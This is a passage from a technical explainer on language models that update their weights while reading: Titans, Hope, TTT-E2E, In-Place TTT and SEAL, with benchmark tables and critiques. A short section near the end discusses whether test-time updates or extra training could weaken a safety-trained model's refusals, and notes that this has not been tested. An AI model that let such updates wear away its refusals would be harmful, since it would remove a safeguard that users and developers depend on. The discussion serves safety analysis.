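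Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise". A large gradient means the memory's answer for this key was far from the value, so the token changes the memory a lot. In the worked example, pair B produces a large gradient the first time and none if it immediately appears again. A surprising token is not necessarily important. A line of random characters would also be hard to predict from its key, so the model has to learn to keep θₜ small for such tokens.

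The carried-over change Sₜ is momentum, which is standard in ordinary training. Behrouz and colleagues use it because a surprising event often comes before tokens that matter but cause little surprise. After several large steps the gradient can become very small, and the memory would then fail to store what follows. With momentum, the earlier surprise continues to change the weights for a while. The model can set ηₜ near zero when the topic changes.

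Momentum causes errors when neighbouring tokens are unrelated. Suppose that in the worked example half of A's update carries over while the memory stores B, and that nothing fades. The memory then adds half of A's update a second time, so B's key returns (0.6, 1.3) instead of (0, 1), and A's key returns (2.28, 1.74) instead of (2, 1).

The term 1 − αₜ is the forgetting gate. The memory keeps all of its earlier contents when αₜ = 0 and discards them all when αₜ = 1. If the memory is a single matrix and there is no momentum, the equations reduce to a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. The two differ only in whether the layer computes the error before or after applying the forgetting gate to the old memory.

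Titans also have "persistent memory", a set of learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. These vectors never change during use, so the name is misleading next to the term "persistent update". They hold knowledge about the task that should be the same for every text.

Behrouz and colleagues attach the memory to attention in three ways:

- In memory as context, the model cuts the text into segments. It looks up the current segment in the memory, then puts the persistent vectors, the retrieved material and the segment side by side and applies attention to all of them. The result of the attention step then updates the memory.
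- In memory as gate, the memory and an attention layer with a short window process the input in parallel. A learned gate combines their outputs.
- In memory as layer, the text passes through the memory first, and the attention layer works on the memory's output.

Memory as context lets attention ignore irrelevant retrieved material and filters what the memory will store. Memory as layer is the most common arrangement in other hybrid models, but it gives attention only what the memory has already compressed.

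### What Titans achieved

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters, the largest on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows the 760-million-parameter models' perplexity on Wikipedia text and their average accuracy on eight tests of word prediction, common sense and question answering.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6% |
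| DeltaNet | 24.37 | 48.9% |
| TTT layers | 24.17 | 49.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4% |
| Titans, memory without attention | 20.04 | 51.5% |
| Titans, memory as context | 19.93 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as gate | 18.61 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as layer | 19.07 | 50.9% |

*Titans* gives an average of 47.3% for TTT layers, but the eight accuracies it lists for them average 49.4%, so the table uses the corrected figure. The Titans memory is clearly better than the Transformer on these measures. It beats the best earlier hybrid by about one point in each column, and the results include no error ranges.

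The differences are much larger on long texts. In one test, models trained on texts of 4,000 tokens had to find a short piece of information in a long distracting text. In the hardest version at 16,000 tokens, TTT layers, DeltaNet and the recurrent model Mamba2 found nothing. The Titans memory alone scored 80.6%, and memory as context scored 95.2%. On an easier version, TTT layers still scored 88.4% and DeltaNet 71.4%, so their failure depends on what they have to remember. Behrouz and colleagues attribute Titans' advantage over TTT layers to momentum and forgetting, which help the memory manage its limited capacity.

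*Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* also reports that a small Titans model beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a benchmark that requires combining facts scattered through very long documents. This comparison favours Titans, because it was fine-tuned for the benchmark and GPT-4 was not. The better evidence is that Titans also beat other small fine-tuned models, including Mamba and a Transformer with a simpler recurrent memory.

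Behrouz and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing them one at a time from the memory without attention. The full version had a perplexity of 27.01 and scored 92.7% on long texts.

| Change | Perplexity | Long-text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting gate | 29.04 | 85.6% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.1% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 90.3% |
| A matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 85.3% |
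| No persistent vectors | 27.63 | 92.5% |

Forgetting, momentum and depth all help, especially on long texts. The convolution, a small filter that mixes neighbouring tokens and is separate from the gradient steps, matters almost as much for perplexity. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the memory's number of layers. The comparisons don't include the same model with its memory frozen during use, so readers can't tell how much of the performance comes from the updates themselves.

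### What an independent reimplementation found

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, tried to rebuild Titans without its code, which Google had not published. The original description did not specify several design choices, such as whether to predict from all segments or only the last, and whether a memory-as-context block can be stacked like an ordinary layer. They stated their own choices and tested the result on three tasks with short inputs of 128 to 512 tokens.

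The first task was to fill in hidden words in news articles. Accuracy was 5.51% with the full model, 5.23% without the memory and 5.58% for a standard Transformer. The memory also helped with film recommendation, raising the average reciprocal rank of the right film (1 for first place, one half for second, and so on) from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44, slightly below the 0.45 of an established model. For predicting temperatures in an electrical transformer, the memory alone had a slightly smaller error than two other models but didn't match the figures in *Titans*.

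Di Nepi and colleagues conclude that the memory consistently helps and that cutting the input into segments hurts performance. Their segments were often only 32 tokens long, so the memory mostly repaired damage caused by the segmentation. The differences on news articles are also tiny. These experiments are a reasonable check that the mechanism works, but they are far too small to confirm or refute the results on long texts.

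Their last experiment is more relevant to learning during use. They trained a model on 30% of the news articles, froze everything except the memory, and kept training the memory on new articles with its key-value loss. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen matrices keep producing the same keys and values while the memory moves away from the state the rest of the model was trained to work with.

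That explanation fits the way these models learn. The outer loop prepares a memory, starting from particular weights, to be useful within one text rather than across thousands of articles in a row. The result is therefore weak evidence against using Titans to read a long document. It is somewhat stronger evidence against expecting its memory to accumulate general knowledge, though it is still only one small experiment.

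### Remembering depends on finding the right key

A maze experiment shows more directly what a Titans memory can and can't retain. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, put the memory into a Transformer that chooses actions, and trained it on recorded examples of perfect behaviour. The model receives a list of up to ten instructions, waits, and then has to repeat it in order. Attention can't reach back far enough, so the model has to store the instructions in its fast weights. It loses a point for each mistake, so a perfect score is 0, and guessing scores about −9.

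The score depended on how the environment labelled the instructions. When each instruction came with its position in the list, and the same label appeared again when the model had to repeat it, the model scored perfectly. When the model instead received a single signal to start repeating, it scored between −5.8 and −5.6. Waide and Lieck's explanation is that, to recall an instruction, the model has to produce a query that resembles the key under which it stored the instruction. A shared label makes this easy, but without one the model has to work out which stored instruction comes next.

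With suitable labels, the model learned dependencies 20 times longer than its attention window and handled sequences 1.7 times longer than any in training. Waide and Lieck still think the approach's greatest limitation is probably catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old. This is the same problem as pair B overwriting pair A, but spread over a long sequence.

### Nested Learning and Hope

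One response to forgetting is to let parts of the model learn at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own data and update frequency. In its account, an ordinary Transformer has only the two extremes of update frequency, since attention adapts to every token and the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never change during use.

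They propose to fill the gap with a "continuum memory system", a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C collects gradients over C tokens and then applies them together:

θ_new = θ − Σ ηₜ ∇L(θ; xₜ), summed over the last C tokens

For language, the loss L is next-token prediction. In a text of 8,192 tokens, a block that updates every 16 tokens would update 512 times, and one that updates every 512 tokens would update 16 times. Behrouz and colleagues argue that these different rates protect knowledge, because when a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it and the model can partly recover it from there. This applies only to information that a slower block has already absorbed, so a fact that appeared once, a few hundred tokens ago, may be lost when the fast block overwrites it.

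Their model Hope combines this chain with a version of Titans that modifies its own learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, describes it as five connected memories. One stores content, and the others produce the keys and values and control the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. In Hope, the address for a given token representation can shift as the model reads, whereas in Titans it always stays the same because the matrices for keys and values are fixed.

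That gives the model more freedom to adapt but makes the process harder to control. *VisionHOPE* found that the unconstrained update hindered stable learning on images and had to limit the step size. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for Hope on language modelling, long texts and learning new material over time. They present it as a proof of concept, and it is too early to treat Hope as a solution to forgetting.

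### What stays fixed and when the memory is cleared

These methods differ in how much of the model they change, and in what the model starts with when it reads the next text.

| Method | Changes during reading | Fixed during use | State at the start of the next text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention and DeltaNet | The memory matrices | The matrices for keys, values and queries, and all other trained weights | Zero |
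| TTT layers | The weights of the small model in each layer | The same, and the learned starting weights | The learned starting weights |
| Titans | The weights of the memory network and its momentum | The same, and the persistent vectors and the weights that control the gates | The learned starting weights |
| Hope | The memory, the parts that produce keys and values and control learning, and feed-forward blocks at several speeds | Any part with an update frequency of zero | Depends on the version |

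TTT layers and Titans start every text from the same learned weights. Waide and Lieck likewise restart the memory for each run through the maze. What the model learns during use disappears with the context, so Behrouz and colleagues classify this kind of test-time training as a form of in-context learning in *Nested Learning*. Sun and colleagues had already proved that their definition of a TTT layer is broad enough to include standard attention, if the "learner" stores its examples and averages the ones most similar to the query.

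Whoever runs the model chooses whether to reset the memory, since the equations don't require it. An operator could save the memory's weights at the end of one conversation and load them at the start of the next. The update would then persist, even though no slow weight had changed. The experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues suggests that a memory trained for single texts might gain little from this, but the memory would still carry over whatever it had stored, including mistakes.

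The forgetting gate fades the contents of the memory without targeting a particular item, so it isn't a substitute for a reset. The delta rule can target one item by storing a zero value under its key, but this also affects overlapping keys. In the worked example, erasing pair A this way makes A's key return (0, 0) as intended, but it also changes what B's key returns from (0, 1) to about (−0.77, 0.26).

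The slow weights of a DeltaNet, TTT or Titans model stay as its developer tested them, both while it reads a text and after a reset. The memory's output still feeds into the layers above it, so it is an open question whether a memory could override a refusal. Hope goes further and updates the kind of feed-forward block that stores a Transformer's trained knowledge. In its nested version, a faster block returns to its starting state whenever the slower block above it completes its own stretch of text, but the slower block keeps learning for longer. Behrouz and colleagues favour models with no boundary between training and use, and such a model may have no natural point at which to clear its slowest blocks. TTT-E2E, from Tandon and colleagues, also updates feed-forward layers during reading, but trains them directly on the next-token loss.

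## Transformers that train their own layers on the text they read

TTT-E2E, a method from Tandon and colleagues, continues a Transformer's ordinary training while it reads. The model's attention covers only recent text, and the training updates compress earlier text into its feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers.

Each memory in Titans or a TTT layer has its own loss for matching keys to values, whereas TTT-E2E (end-to-end) has a single next-token loss at the end of the network. In a model with 760 million parameters, replacing the separate key-value losses with this single one lowered the average loss from 2.819 to 2.806. The same kind of Transformer without any updates had a loss of 2.827.

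### A toy model without attention

Tandon and colleagues introduce the method with a two-block Transformer with all its attention layers removed, so it predicts each token from the previous one alone. Suppose a story has a character named Ms Okafor. If the network's weights stay fixed, it gives "Okafor" the same low probability after the tenth "Ms" as after the first. If it takes a gradient step after every token, it raises that probability once it has read the name, because its weights now store information from the earlier text.

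The results depend on how the developer trained the starting weights W₀. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a text of T tokens with the weights held still:

L_naive(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(W₀)

TTT-E2E minimises the loss that the model will actually have during use, when each prediction comes from weights that have already learned from the earlier tokens:

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The outer loop minimises this loss using gradients of gradients. This preparation brought the toy network's performance close to that of full attention, which covers the whole text.

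An example with a single weight w shows why ordinary training can choose a bad starting point. Suppose half of all texts have the loss (w − 1)², the other half have the loss 4(w + 1)², and the model takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.125. The step moves w a quarter of the way to 1 on the first kind of text and all the way to −1 on the second.

| Starting weight | Average loss without an update | Average loss after one step |
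|---|---|---|
| −0.6, the best fixed weight | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 1, the best weight to update from | 8 | 0 |

Ordinary training gives −0.6, the best compromise for a weight that stays fixed. A starting weight of 1 is far worse without an update but perfect after one, because the first kind of text needs no change and a single step corrects the weight for the second. The real outer loss also counts predictions made before the first update, so training on it would not produce a starting weight that suits one kind of text so much better than the other.

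### The working design

Updating after every token is slow, as it is for TTT layers, and it is also unstable, because a single odd token can produce an enormous gradient. TTT-E2E therefore averages the gradients over a batch of b tokens:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in batch i

All predictions in a batch now use the same weights. The toy model, with batches of 16, therefore had no access to the tokens it had just read, and its loss climbed towards the end of each batch. The full model solves this with sliding-window attention, which covers a fixed number of recent tokens. The window must be at least as long as a batch. Tandon and colleagues use a window of 8,000 tokens and batches of 1,000, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Larger batches clearly raised the loss, while smaller ones made training unstable and used the hardware poorly.

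The updates change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. The attention, embedding and normalisation layers stay fixed because changing them as well made the outer loop unstable. In a 24-block model, updating only the last one or three blocks gave too little storage, and the model fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. Updating the last six was enough to keep up, and updating twelve was no better.

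Each updated block has a second MLP that stays fixed, which Tandon and colleagues describe as safe storage for knowledge from pre-training. They made the MLPs throughout the network narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same. They don't compare this design with one that has a single MLP per updated block, so we don't know how much knowledge the second MLP saves. The fixed MLP also doesn't prevent the updated one from changing the model's behaviour, since later layers receive the output of both.

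The model also trains on the text it generates, taking a gradient step whenever the new tokens fill a batch of 1,000. Tandon and colleagues tested this by giving the model 8,000 tokens from a book and having it write another 8,000. Another language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, predicted this continuation better than one written by a model with full attention, and the researchers found about 20 samples reasonable. The test is weak, because predictable text can still be wrong or dull. It is also little evidence of how the method would handle a long chain of reasoning, where the model could train on an early mistake and build on it.

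### Loss and speed on long texts

The main experiments used models with three billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens of web text. Tandon and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy on books for each text length up to 128,000 tokens and measured the loss on other books. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention by about the same margin at every length. The model with the same window but no updates had the highest loss at 128,000 tokens. Its loss, like those of Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, got worse relative to full attention as the texts grew longer.

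TTT-E2E processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention on an Nvidia H100 processor. The speedup comes from its limited attention window, and other models with fixed-size memory share this advantage. Nvidia's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a 35-fold speedup at two million tokens, but the published loss measurements stop at 128,000.

Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of the text, and part of it exists before any update. For the first 1,000 tokens the two models perform the same computation with different weights, yet TTT-E2E already has the lower loss. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because its starting weights only have to suit the first batch, since the updates will produce new weights for later batches, whereas fixed weights have to suit every position. By the end of the text the two models have almost the same loss.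 The lead therefore comes largely from specialised starting weights. The results on later tokens are better evidence that the updates help, because TTT-E2E keeps up with full attention there and a model with the same attention window but no updates does not.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, report the opposite pattern for a method that does not change the weights. After every 256 tokens, their model makes extra passes over the tokens it has just read to refine the keys and values that attention stored for them. Its loss starts higher than an ordinary model's but becomes lower as the text goes on. With one extra pass, it matched the ordinary model's loss on unfamiliar code using 2.1 times less context. This is a clearer sign of learning from the text, although the experiment used a smaller model and texts of at most 16,000 tokens.

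It is also uncertain how TTT-E2E would perform in a much larger model. Its lead over full attention shrank until models reached about 760 million parameters and training data reached about 48 billion tokens, then mostly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues expect the same trend in large commercial training runs, but their results still showed a slight decline with model size.

### Poor recall and expensive training

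A model with a lower average loss can't necessarily retrieve a specific detail from the text. Tandon and colleagues tested whether their three-billion-parameter models could retrieve a pass-key hidden in long texts. The last column of the table gives the share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers.

| Text length | Full attention | Window without updates | TTT-E2E | Share within the window |
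|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's success rate at finding the pass-key was about equal to the chance that a randomly placed pass-key would fall inside its window, so its updated weights apparently contributed nothing to this task. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression discards details that seem irrelevant, and the pass-key has nothing to do with the surrounding text. Saka also found in experiments that next-token updates teach a model style and vocabulary rather than facts it can retrieve. A model that had read a long contract this way would probably predict its wording well, but it would not be a reliable source for the exact terms of a clause outside the window. NVIDIA compares the updated weights to a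 brain and document retrieval to a notepad, and expects people to keep using retrieval when details matter.

Other models with fast weights do better on this kind of test. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) introduces a method that processes text in chunks but keeps a separate learning rate and momentum for each token. Its models, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters, found a pass-key over 90% of the time in texts eight times longer than those they were trained on.

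The other weakness of TTT-E2E is that its outer loop makes training slow on short texts. Training took 3.4 times as long as for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, although it was 1.2 times faster at 128,000. Developers do most pre-training on short texts, so the slowdown affects the stage that uses the most compute. One cause is that FlashAttention, the standard software for fast attention, can't compute the gradients of gradients that the outer loop needs. Tandon and colleagues propose, but did not try, writing a version that can, or starting from an ordinary pre-trained Transformer and preparing it for updates in a short final stage.

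### In-Place Test-Time Training

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do start from existing models. In most current Transformers, an MLP expands each token's representation into a longer vector z, and a final matrix, W_down, maps it back to its original size. Their method updates only this matrix, in every sixth layer. For each token, z serves as the key, and the value v is a learned mixture of the embeddings (the model's initial vectors for tokens) of nearby tokens, including the next one. After each chunk of text, the layer applies

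W_down ← W_down + η Σ vₜ zₜᵀ, summed over the tokens in the chunk

This is the additive rule of linear attention. It lacks the delta rule's error correction, but it is fast because the processor can compute the changes for many chunks at once and then add them up. The layer applies each change only to later chunks and returns to its original weights at the end of a document. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

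Many earlier memory layers derive the stored value from the current token. Feng and colleagues argue that storing the next token is more useful for prediction. If a text contains "code 4471", the update links the activation for "code" to the embedding of "4471", which raises the score of "4471" when "code" appears again. They prove that this happens on average if different tokens have nearly perpendicular embeddings and unrelated positions in the text have no average effect. The second condition excludes the kind of interference that made pair B damage pair A in the earlier example. The proof is a good reason to choose the next token as the value but does not show that the memory will stay accurate over a long text.

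An existing model needs more training before it can use these updates. Feng and colleagues initialized the new components so that the model at first behaved as before, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens. They gave an unmodified copy the same training and compared the two on RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining information in long texts.

| Text length | Copy without updates | In-Place TTT |
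|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 32,000 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |

In-Place TTT's advantage peaks at 64,000 tokens and then halves, although the paper describes it as widening with length. Two larger models showed similar gains at 64,000 tokens, with 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.7 for Qwen3-14B-Base. YaRN, a common technique for extending a model's context window, raised the Qwen model's score by 13.4 points, and In-Place TTT added another 1.2. The gains are consistent but small, and the paper gives no error ranges.

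It is also unclear how much of the improvement on Qwen3-4B comes from changing weights during use. For those tests, Feng and colleagues capped the norm of each chunk's change at 0.00001. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a matrix with a million entries of 0.01 has a norm of 10. The norm of 128 capped changes added together would be at most 0.00128 before multiplication by η, whose value the paper doesn't give. Unless η is large, the matrix hardly changes, and the extra training may have improved the model in some other way. Running the trained model with its updates switched off would show how much they contribute, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

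### Later work

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also adapts existing models but changes what they store. The stored value comes from the model's internal representation at the next position, which reflects the preceding text, whereas a token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears. This improved Llama-3.1-8B by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B-v0.3 by 3.7 on LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on the same in-place update but applies it selectively, depending on the query.

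*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses prepared starting weights for problem-solving. The model first generates a set of reasoning traces for a problem, trains a LoRA adapter on them, and then writes the final solution with the adapter applied. The outer loop trains the starting weights to improve the final solution.

Qwen3-14B-Base appears to be the largest model on which researchers have tested this kind of update. According to Lee and colleagues, Kimi K3, a recent open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as Qwen3-14B-Base.

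### No evidence yet from safety-trained models

As far as their papers report, neither Tandon and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues updated a model that had been through safety training. Tandon and colleagues used base models, which have learned only to predict text, and left instruction tuning and reinforcement learning out of scope. Feng and colleagues trained some models from scratch and started from pre-trained models for the rest. Neither group measured harmful compliance, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse them after 128 updates.

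Adding safety training to TTT-E2E would raise the same problem as in the toy model. If the developer trained the model to refuse with its updates switched off, the training would shape only the starting weights, while a user with a long document would get responses from the updated weights. Running the updates during safety training would fix this, but would require computing more gradients of gradients. With In-Place TTT, a developer could start from a finished chat model, but the method's additional training on billions of tokens might weaken refusals before anyone used the model.

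## Models that write their own training data

TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT train the model on the original text. In SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes new training data about the text, called a self-edit, and then trains on that data. A self-edit can also specify training settings, such as the learning rate.

Lampinen and colleagues' results with model-written rephrasings and inferences gave some reason to expect that training a model on data it writes itself would help. Earlier methods prompted a model for such material and trained on whatever it produced. SEAL adds reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to teach the model which self-edits work.

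### An update inside a reinforcement loop

The inner update is ordinary fine-tuning. The model, with weights θ, receives a passage and a prompt that asks for a list of its implications. The list is the self-edit, SE. The software trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the self-edit with the next-token loss, which gives new weights θ′:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The updated model then answers a set of questions, τ, without the passage in its prompt.

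The outer loop runs before the model goes into use and teaches it to write better self-edits. For each practice passage C, the model writes several of them. The software tries each one on a separate copy of the model and assigns a reward:

r = 1 if training on SE improves the model's accuracy on τ, and 0 otherwise

In their reading experiments, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter version, in which only the best of five self-edits received a 1.

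SEAL avoids the gradients of gradients that TTT-E2E needs by treating each reward as a fixed number. Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable. They settled on a simpler rule called ReST-EM. For N passages with M self-edits each, its gradient is

−(1/NM) Σ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

Here p(SE | C) is the probability that the model gives to a self-edit after reading the passage. Self-edits with a reward of zero drop out of the sum, so training doesn't push the model away from them. The remaining terms give the gradient of the next-token loss on the successful self-edits, so ReST-EM amounts to fine-tuning the model on those.

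The reward for a self-edit depends on the model's current weights, so a self-edit that helps the current model may not help a later one. The model therefore writes new self-edits in every round.

After each trial, the software discards the adapter it trained on the self-edit. The changes from ReST-EM stay in the model and are meant to improve how it writes training data, rather than to store the facts in the practice passages.

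### One passage through the loop

For example, an invented passage might read, "The lighthouse at Marren Point opened in 1874. After a fire in 1921, its keeper, Ada Thorne, replaced the oil lamp with an electric one." The passage comes with five questions, such as who installed the electric lamp and when the lighthouse opened. Before any update, the model answers one correctly by guessing that an old lighthouse burned oil.

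The model writes five self-edits. One of them reads:

- The lighthouse at Marren Point opened in 1874.
- The Marren Point lighthouse used an oil lamp for 47 years.
- Ada Thorne was the keeper of the Marren Point lighthouse in 1921.
- Ada Thorne installed an electric lamp after the fire.
- The fire killed the previous keeper.

The software trains a copy of the model on the passage and these lines, then asks the questions. It repeats this with three random seeds because results vary between training runs. Suppose the copies average four correct answers out of five. Another self-edit, which contains only the statement that lighthouses help ships avoid rocks, leaves the score at one. The other three self-edits score two or three.

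The first list scores highest, so ReST-EM trains the model to write it in response to this passage. The passage never mentions a previous keeper, so the list's last line is made up. None of the five questions covers that line, so it doesn't lower the score, and the model learns to write it along with the useful ones.

### Results on reading passages

Zweiger and colleagues ran this loop on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which pairs Wikipedia passages with questions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, and two rounds of ReST-EM with 50 practice passages each. The test covered 974 questions on 200 other passages. In one version the model trained on each passage separately, and in the other it trained on all 200 in a single run. These are the results in the paper's first version, from June 2025:

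| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and self-edits, before reinforcement | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and self-edits, after reinforcement (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could use to answer questions, which fits Saka's results with next-token updates. Adding self-edits from the untrained writer raised the score from 33.5% to 39.7%, and training the writer with reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%.

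SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, is less impressive than it looks. The 0.7-point lead in the first column is about seven questions. The lead is wider with 200 passages together, but in that setting even the untrained Qwen model's self-edits did better than GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 was also not trained on this reward.

The wording of the prompt matters as much as the reinforcement. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts on single passages:

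| Prompt | Before reinforcement | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Make a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Make a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Asking the model for rewrites, without reinforcement learning, gave better results than using the original prompt with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still improved the results for every prompt. The paper reports gains of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but its numbers show a gain of only 2.5 points for the long-list prompt.

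Even the best version got 44% of the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the base model can fully understand its passages when they are in the prompt, so a user who still has the text is better off putting it there. In VentureBeat's *Beyond static AI*, co-author Jyothish Pari similarly recommends that companies put only carefully chosen knowledge into the weights and keep facts that change in an external store.

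Training the model to write self-edits also takes a lot of computation. Computing each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit requires 750 of these trials and takes about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. After this training, a new passage needs only one self-edit and one update. In a later VentureBeat article, *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, Pari said that updating weights during use would still require new systems infrastructure.

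### The ARC experiment

Zweiger and colleagues also applied SEAL to the per-puzzle training procedure of Akyürek and colleagues. Here the self-edit consists of training settings and contains no new sentences or grids. The model turns four kinds of data transformation on or off, chooses whether the loss covers all tokens or only the outputs, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes.

The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, was trained by reinforcement on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. It then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. The success rate was 20% without reinforcement and zero when the examples were only in the prompt.

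We can conclude very little about solving ARC from these numbers. Zweiger and colleagues picked the puzzles because the model could solve them with the best training settings, so the hand-written settings from Akyürek and colleagues scored 100%. One fixed choice of settings therefore works for all eight puzzles, and the model could have reached 72.5% by learning to output something close to it for every puzzle. Five attempts at the same puzzle are also not independent, and a single puzzle accounts for 12.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that reinforcement can teach a small model to avoid bad settings, but it gives no evidence that the model can choose settings to suit a particular puzzle.

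### Forgetting over successive edits

In most of these experiments, the model starts each passage from the same weights. Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a stream of passages, kept the update from each one, and retested the model on all the earlier passages after every update.

Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually over eight successive edits, though it never collapsed completely. Standard errors were about two to four percentage points on most scores. The test shows that forgetting happens, but eight edits are too few to show how a model would perform after hundreds.

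The damage seems to come from storing the passages one after another, as it did with pairs A and B in the matrix memory. A lack of storage space probably isn't the main cause, because an adapter of the same rank raised accuracy across 200 passages when their data was mixed in one training run.

SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so the outer loop doesn't reward self-edits for preserving knowledge of earlier ones. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that lower scores on old tasks. Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, citing another paper. SEAL may not gain this advantage in its current form, because its inner update is supervised fine-tuning.

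### Letting the model choose the strategy

In SEAL, people still write the instruction that asks the model for implications or rewrites. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, had the model write this instruction too, along with six training settings. They used Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, because earlier Qwen models often failed to produce usable instructions.

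In each round, the model proposed five instructions and applied each of them three times to 50 passages. One variant relied on the model's weights alone to carry lessons into the next round. The other also showed the model an archive with the two best and two worst instructions so far, starting with four from SEAL's own experiments. Cheong and colleagues compared both variants with two of SEAL's fixed prompts on 200 test passages:

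| Rounds of training | Fixed prompt: implications | Fixed prompt: rewrite | Own instructions | Own instructions with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own strategies never beat the rewriting prompt's starting score. They briefly came close with the archive, but the archive had supplied that prompt as an example. In that setup, the model ended up combining paraphrases with lists of implications. Without the archive, it settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which preserve few of the facts needed to answer SQuAD questions. This was partly because the researchers' prompt had encouraged unconventional strategies.

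Each test score for the model's own instructions comes from one instruction applied to all 200 passages, so a single bad choice can lower the score sharply. The instruction that scored 4.4% used a learning rate one and a half times SEAL's, which Cheong and colleagues say severely degraded the edited model. Similar failures on the practice passages went into the archive, and the model then chose safer settings. One of the archive's bad examples came from an earlier test by Zweiger and colleagues, who gave the model a passage with no instruction. Training on the result produced an accuracy of 13.8%, compared with 32.7% for a model with no update.

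Both variants soon stopped exploring. With the archive, the average similarity between the five instructions in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and their training settings became identical. ReST-EM contributes to this by training the model to imitate a few winners, which then supply most of the next round's candidates.

The decline of the rewriting prompt is harder to explain. In the original SEAL experiment, two rounds of reinforcement raised its score from 49.4% to 55.6%, whereas here four rounds lowered it from 50.3% to 40.7%. Cheong and colleagues found that the rewrites grew shorter over the same rounds. They suspect that longer rewrites contain more factual errors, so selection favoured short, safe ones that left out too much. But they had also changed the model, the grader and the number of winners per passage, among other things, and removed the original passage from the training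 data. Any of these changes could be responsible. Still, SEAL's gains may depend on its exact set-up, and repeated training on winners can lower the score used to pick them.

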